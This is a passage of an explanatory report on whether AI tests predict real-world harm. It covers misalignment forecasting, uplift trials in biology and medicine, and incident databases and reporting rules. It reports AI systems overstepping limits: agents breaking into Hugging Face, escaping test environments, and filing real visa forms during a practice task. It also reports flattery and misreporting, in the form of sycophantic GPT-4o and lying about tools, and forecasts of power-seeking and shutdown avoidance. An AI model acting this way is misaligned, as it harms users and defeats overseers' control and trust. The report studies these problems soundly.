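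*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two members of the team, extended this to five models and 19 categories. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within 11-fold of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Even so, old public conversations were enough to show which faults were common and which were rare, and they elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use.

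The forecasts were much worse for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as elsewhere. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight of their misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

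Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Neither method could be checked against records of real use, and the researchers suggest that both may be measuring general quality. They also worry that an OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

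For outside evaluators, the most useful result may be that the method works without access to a model's private reasoning. For the misalignment categories in the paper, Williams and colleagues found that the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold when the grader could not read that reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Outsiders may have more trouble reproducing the released product. OpenAI ran the WildChat prompts through its full set of safety systems, whereas outsiders often test a model through its API, the connection programmers use. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), both how a model is accessed and whether it can search the web affect its output.

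### A flattering model that passed its tests

Realistic test conversations help only if evaluators measure the relevant behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

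OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review of an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

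By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It later said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.

No test had forecast a rate of sycophancy, so none had wrongly forecast a low one. The user trial is more instructive. Real users talked to the real product, which avoided most of the errors that affect a simulation. The trial still missed the sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery.

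Deployment simulation could have had the same problem. Its 20 categories include encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions but not flattery itself, so the automated auditor would have had to recognise flattery as a fault without a category for it. But the case does not show how often tests miss something important. The update was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it is well known because it went wrong.

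### Behaviours too rare for an ordinary test

Users noticed the flattery within days because it was common. But a behaviour far too rare to appear in an ordinary test could still occur every day in a popular chatbot. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such behaviours from a much smaller sample. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

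Chatbots can answer the same query differently each time. If a query produces dangerous instructions in three replies out of 1,000, a tester who asks it once will probably see a safe answer. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that a reply will show the behaviour being tested for. They then look at how *p* rises among the riskiest queries.

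Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one query in *n* reaches. *Q*(1,000), for example, is roughly what to expect from the worst of 1,000 queries. To forecast *Q* for a larger number, they convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. This follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, if the scores have a common type of distribution. By definition, the share of queries above the score for *Q*(*n*) is 1/*n*. Therefore

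−log *n* = *a*ψ + *b*, so ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a* and *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ))

(The paper prints the middle step with −*b*, but +*b* follows from the line before it.) The researchers find *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold.

With invented figures, suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries have a *p* of at least 0.01%, and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least 0.1%. Then −log *Q* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter, the forecast is as follows:

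| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A query that works 2% of the time is a serious weakness, because an attacker can send it repeatedly. Even without such a query, small risks add up. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 39% chance that at least one will.

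Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were. Underestimating the probability is the more dangerous error for safety. The method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

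They also gave Claude various roles, such as medical or sales assistant, and forecast whether it would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down when answering multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

These results come from test sets, not from real use. The same model wrote the queries for the small sample and the large one, so the researchers knew that the two were alike. Real attackers change their methods when one fails, and Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts remain when queries change. To save computing power, most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas, instead of judging whether a whole answer would help someone. In a smaller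 experiment that checked full replies, the forecasts remained accurate. The largest sets they forecast were at most 1,000 times the size of the test sample, and far smaller than the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

Estimating the probability that a query elicits a harmful reply takes many samples if such replies are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a reply in the estimate. This makes it practical to measure the risk from a given query, but someone still has to supply the queries.

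Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for deployment simulation. A developer could replay more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then give each one less weight. This would reveal rarer faults in situations found in old conversations, but not how a new model might misuse a tool that its predecessor never had.

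## Do measured capabilities and behaviours lead to harm?

OpenAI's forecasts cover only how a model behaves. Testing whether that behaviour leads to harm requires studies of people, such as novices in a laboratory, patients deciding whether to call an ambulance, users in distress, and criminals attacking computers. The strongest evidence comes from biology, where researchers ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025.

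### A ratio for uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues, who want safety research to measure uplift, propose a ratio for it:

*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

If 10% of people complete a task with a search engine and 30% complete it when they also have a chatbot, *U* is 3. Both groups need ordinary tools such as web search, or *U* will include gains from information anyone can look up. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the model to attempt the task alone. They divide the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or AI alone, whichever is higher. A result below 1 means people with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone.

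Researchers can use *U* to compare studies that score performance differently, but it does not show how often people succeed. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a *U* of 5. Among 100 people who try, the first rise adds four successes and the second adds 40. Anyone estimating harm therefore needs the difference between the two rates and the number of people who will try.

If nobody succeeds without AI, *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small study, this can also happen by chance. If 2% of novices could do a task unaided, a control group of 76 would have no successes about 22% of the time.

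Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, such as a *U* of 5, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as reassurance. They say researchers who want to claim a model is safe should state in advance what range of effects would be harmless, then show that the real effect lies within it.

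Few earlier studies come close to this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks, four of which reported no figure for uplift. The other five reported values between 0.94 and 2.5, mostly for written plans or research tasks. These values can vary for the same model. Anthropic reported a *U* of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at release, but 1.5 in its next comparison.

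### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic found that people's plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4's help as without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that uplift in trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards.

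*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models help novices do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

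The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but its inventory included irrelevant materials, and they received no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and general AI training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

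Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also got further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

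Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

| Estimate | People with AI ÷ people without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the core tasks, from the combined model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
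| A typical task of this kind, from the combined model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

### Why both sides can claim the result

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of AI. Fewer people finished with AI than without it, which could suggest that benchmarks exaggerate the danger, but two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

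The combined estimate gives some support to the benchmarks, with an 85.5% probability that AI helped, but its interval also includes no effect and a slight hindrance.

The range even includes the uplift that forecasters expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions made before the results were known by 77 people, including 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it, a *U* of about 2.3. Anthropic's figure of 2.5 for written plans is also below the upper limit of 2.62, although writing a plan and growing cells are different tasks.

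The trial does provide evidence against larger effects. A fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a safety concern, lies well outside all three intervals. The forecasters also overestimated how often novices would succeed. At a true rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%.

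A precautionary threshold can still be justified after this result. Developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out significant help to novices, and a doubling would arguably be significant. But the trial undermines the inference that if a model beats virologists on a test, a novice using it can do what a virologist does.

### On the screen and at the bench

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave people eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did long coding tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of this interval nearly equals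 the upper end of the one from the laboratory.

Both studies used models from the first half of 2025, so better models do not explain the difference. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. But the two studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to questions, while Hong and colleagues counted people who had produced living cells or correct DNA.

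Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A developer that tests only the model may therefore overestimate how well a novice will do with it, even on the same questions.

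Participants may have done poorly in the laboratory because they lacked tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The novices may also not have known how to use the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

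Hong and colleagues also report that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but chose correctly about as often as people without it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

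Because the advice novices got was bad, the models' high scores on expert-written questions did not even predict how well they would answer a novice. If the advice had been good and people had failed to carry it out, the benchmarks would have measured the models correctly and missed only people's failure to use it. Hong and colleagues suggest that high scores didn't lead to good advice because experts phrase questions precisely and can spot a wrong answer, while novices often can't do either.

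The explanation also matters for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, a repeat of the trial might find a larger uplift, but if the main obstacle was novices' lack of manual skill, it might not. The finding covers only the models' advice, and nobody has yet reported a randomised laboratory trial of novices using models from 2026.

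Developers release new models faster than researchers can run such trials. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that developers launched four new frontier models while this trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. By comparison, he estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between. That would work only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

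### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even a large uplift in the laboratory would be several steps from an outbreak. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Someone intending harm would have to obtain the supplies, avoid detection and work with a dangerous virus. But the trial may also have understated the danger, because such a person could spend longer than eight weeks on the work, build better tools around the model or already be an expert.

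Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a harmless task can stand in for a dangerous one. Researchers would describe tasks by features such as the expertise and materials they require, then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on others with similar features. They propose a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is a low bar because uplift on one task would then explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on another. Researchers also could not run the final check on a real biological attack.

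The only evidence on the last link is people's judgements. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that human activity, including a laboratory accident, would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial, the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

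The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold uplift for novices to roughly double the risk. Uplift and harm need not rise in proportion, partly because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

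A medical trial had a clearer result, though it tested older models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the possible conditions and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

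| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure, even though the models had the relevant knowledge. Some users left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion when the model made one.

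The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They tried exam-style medical questions and conversations in which another model played the patient, but neither predicted the failures they had seen with real people. The simulated patients described their symptoms more fully than real people did and made better use of the replies, so developers who test a medical chatbot this way may overestimate how well it will work for real patients.

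The models' own results also depended heavily on the choice of test. A developer would have reported about 95% if it measured only whether a model could name the condition, but 56% if it measured whether the model recommended the right level of care, which matters more to somebody deciding whether to call an ambulance. The 56% figure is much closer to how people did, although it is still too high.

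None of the participants was ill, so the study measured decisions rather than injuries. It shows that chatbots failed to deliver the benefit that their scores implied, but it does not show that they made people less safe than their usual sources would have. Newer models may ask more follow-up questions and get more of the relevant facts from users. Testing that requires another trial with people, because the earlier tests left out interaction with users.

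### Conversations with people in distress

OpenAI has published both test scores and real-use estimates of how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

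These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been just as distressed without it, and some may have found it helpful.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an update to GPT-5 that it had developed with advice from clinicians. It tested the new version on difficult conversations and also estimated how much less often poor responses occurred in real use. From the published scores, one can calculate the reduction on the test and compare the two:

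| Topic | Poor responses on the test, before and after | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test and the estimates from real use agree on the direction of change for all three topics. They agree closely on its size only for suicide and self-harm, and the test overestimated the improvement for the other two. This assumes that both comparisons used the same earlier version. OpenAI wrote the standard for a good response and graded the responses itself. When clinicians judged the same responses, they often disagreed with one another.

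In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The complaint alone doesn't establish that ChatGPT encouraged him, and records of his conversations can't show by themselves whether he would have lived without the chatbot.

Researchers have measured some milder outcomes. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The study also can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

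Test scores and estimates of poor responses cannot replace a comparison of self-harm rates. A health agency could compare those rates before and after an update like OpenAI's, or between users of different models.

### Scores on hacking tests and recorded attacks

AI models have improved rapidly on tests of hacking skill. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. If these scores predict harm, cyberattacks that use AI should have become more common or more damaging.

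Criminals and spies have used AI. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It also reported that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which made it less useful to the attackers.

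The case came after scores had risen, as one would expect if the tests measure a skill that attackers can use. It does not show how many attacks AI has caused. Anthropic could see this attack only because the group used its model. A skilled group might also have broken into the same organisations without AI, so a count of AI-assisted attacks may include some that would have happened anyway.

Counts of disclosed cases could also rise just because detection improves. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so better scores might be followed by fewer successful attacks. Separating these effects would require a consistent measure of all attacks, with and without AI, and of the damage they did.

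Uplift experiments avoid some of this trouble because researchers choose who gets the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list only one uplift experiment for cyber. Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a hacking challenge with and without its Llama 3 model, and found no significant improvement. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. A model can also cause damage without a human attacker to assist, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

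### Which links researchers have tested

The entries cover the studies described above.

| Domain | From test score to the model's behaviour with users | From the model's behaviour to what people do | From what people do to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Partly. Models with high scores often gave novices wrong advice. | One randomised trial with mid-2025 models. It found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling. | Forecasts only |
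| Medical advice | Partly. Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how conversations with real people went. | One randomised trial with 2024 models. They did not improve people's decisions about invented cases. | Not measured |
| Mental health | OpenAI's own comparison. Direction agreed on three topics, and size on one. | A four-week study linked heavy use to loneliness but could not establish the cause. | Allegations in court, but no measured effect on deaths or self-harm |
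| Cyber | Individual cases show that models can carry out real attacks. | One small experiment with a 2024 model found no significant uplift. | Individual attacks, but no rate to compare with test scores |

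## What records of harm exist, and what they miss

The trials with novices, patients and chatbot users measured what people did with AI, but not the injuries or losses that might follow. Data on those harms has to come from public incident databases, developers' misuse reports, court cases and legally required reports. To compare any of these with a test result, researchers need to know which model was involved, how much people had used it, and what share of actual cases was recorded.

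| Record | Who enters a case | What triggers an entry | Who knows the model version | Who knows the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a source, and editors write the entry | A public allegation that AI caused or nearly caused harm | Readers, if a source names it | Nobody using the database |
| OECD incidents monitor | Software that scans the news | Coverage of a harm, or of something that could lead to one | Readers, if an article names it | Nobody using the monitor |
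| Developers' misuse reports | The developer | The developer detects misuse and decides to publish | The developer | The developer |
| Complaints and court cases | Injured people, opposing lawyers, prosecutors and judges | Somebody has a grievance and knows whom to blame | The parties, if it comes out in evidence | Usually nobody in the case |
| Legally required reports | The developer | An event fits the legal definition | The developer | The developer |

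### Public databases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor checks that each submitted news story, court filing or other public source describes a specific event, and that the harm went beyond ordinary inconvenience and probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry.

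Editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, they count an event in which a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one in which the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They also leave out errors that occur only in testing and wrong answers that nobody relied on.

Editors can record an incident only if it has a public source. The family of the man whose chatbot mistook his heart attack for indigestion would have to link the harm to the chatbot and tell a journalist, a court or the public before editors could add his case.

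The AI Incident Database held over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Two years later, the highest incident number on its home page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*) was 1697. The total is slightly lower because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

The growth in entries is poor evidence that harm has become more common. Editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026 (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026) and 148 between May and July, a rise of 37%. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. After noticing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, for example, he searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and without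 those 15 the rise would be 23%. Other entries added between May and July describe much older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

Entries also often lack the detail needed to compare them with test results. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to name the product or model when they know it, but accept entries where the exact model is unknown. Eleven of the 148 entries concern chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers, and at least seven of their titles name ChatGPT but not the model. OpenAI has run many models under that name. The flattering version of GPT-4o was live for less than a week in April 2025, so "ChatGPT, April 2025" could refer to that version or to the one it replaced.

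The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (*AIM*, 2025), which had about 17,000 entries in September 2026, ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Software finds the entries in news articles, and AI writes the summaries and labels. The monitor lists both incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but haven't (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*).

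Hazards account for much of the difference in size. Of the monitor's 16 latest entries in mid-September, eight were incidents and eight were hazards. The hazards included a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI would crash the price of Bitcoin. The software can also count the same event twice or merge separate events into one entry. Two of the eight incidents seem to come from the same Anthropic report on misuse, and another combines the attack on Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

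The total also counts every entry equally, regardless of how much harm it describes. One of the September incidents was a romance scam in Taiwan in which criminals used AI to change their voices and defrauded more than 20,000 people. It counts the same as the argument about Bitcoin.

The OECD uses total AI news as a denominator and reports that incidents have fallen as a share of it, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But total AI news reflects what journalists write about, not how much people use AI. If harms and use both doubled while coverage of new products tripled, the share would fall even though the risk per user stayed the same. In early 2025 the OECD was planning to accept direct submissions and add court rulings, which would make its incident monitor less dependent on the news.

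### Misuse reports and court cases

Developers can see misuse that journalists would not hear about. In September 2026, according to the OECD's summaries of news coverage, Anthropic reported that hostile groups had used Claude for military and espionage work, and that it had blocked attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. A developer can link such cases to a specific model and knows how many people used that model.

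However, misuse reports mostly record attempts. A developer may close the account of someone asking about missile software without learning whether a missile was ever built. The reports also cover only cases on the developer's own services that it found and chose to describe.

Court cases are a better source for false citations in legal filings. Nineteen of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup concern errors in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. Several describe judges sanctioning lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. A false citation appears in a public document, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check it. Courts can still miss some. One entry alleges that an Indian tribunal relied on invented precedents in a 2024 ruling. Courts know how many documents lawyers file, but not how many of them AI helped to write, so they can't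 calculate an error rate for AI-assisted filings.

Injuries don't reliably lead to lawsuits, because a family has to suspect the chatbot, find the conversations, and pay for a lawyer or persuade one to take the case. If the family does sue, the evidence may identify the exact model, which news stories seldom do. But people rarely sue over small losses, and a settlement can leave the cause in dispute.

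Prosecutions are also unlikely to produce a record when an AI agent breaks into a computer by itself. The main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that when an AI system acts alone, there is no clear person to hold responsible.

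### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting could reach cases that never become news. These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, which developers must also monitor | Depends on severity |
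| California's SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | In force from the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
| US federal practices of October 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing, though the agencies ask for reports of control incidents and near-misses | None |

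Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act would come closest to collecting data on outcomes from everyday use. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to gather and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to national authorities. But both depend on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed in July 2026. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

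The rules in force cover few of the events that have worried people. Fischer and Presta say that no known escape by an AI agent from a test environment has clearly met the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois. In the EU, a serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably involved none of these. The European Commission's non-binding guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The EU's AI Office nonetheless judged OpenAI's report of the attack insufficient and opened an investigation.

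A death after a chatbot's bad medical advice might well count as a serious incident in the EU, but the developer can't report a death it doesn't know about.

None of these regimes appears to have published any figures by December 2026. The New York and Illinois rules and the EU's rules for high-risk systems had not yet begun. California's SB 53 calls for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Since no escape has clearly met the California definition, the first summary could contain few or none of the cases that developers disclosed in 2026.

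### The federal definitions

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. Hoefer says the reporting process that the White House's Super Intelligence Force initiated in October 2026 will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents.

The document that NIST published on 16 October with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is narrower. It contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. According to National Law Review, the document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the agent's task or keeping it under human oversight. A control near-miss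 is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the criminal is treated as the source of the instruction, so the agent's obedience is not the primary cause of a control incident. By contrast, Anthropic's model submitted real visa forms to the State Department while working on a practice one, which Hoefer thinks looks a lot like a control incident.

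A control incident can occur without harming anyone outside the company, and most harm from AI involves no control incident. For example, a chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion hasn't broken any limit on its task, and a voice-cloning program that a scammer uses is working as instructed. Only 11 of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup concern agents and cybersecurity, and in several of those, people used AI to attack somebody or tricked it into misbehaving.

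The practices also focus on training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA says they are particularly for unreleased models that run with reduced safeguards. They may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

The practice on preserving evidence may be the most useful for comparing tests with events. Developers would keep the model's weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, and time-stamped logs, as far as an investigation needs them. An investigator could then identify exactly which model had acted, which is often impossible from the public databases. After meeting their legal duties, developers would also voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA.

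Hoefer expects a collection of such reports to show which events look alarming in an evaluation but rarely progress toward harm. That would help show whether evaluations predict real-world harm, provided that companies report the harmless cases as fully as the harmful ones. They have a reason not to, because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would also be useful to anyone suing the company.

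NIST may later address a wider range of harms. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering new guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also recommended common formats for documenting incidents. A common format would make it easier to combine records that now follow different definitions. For example, the AI Incident Database usually excludes an event that a built-in safeguard stopped, but the federal definition of a near-miss could include it.

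### Incidents that the victims never noticed

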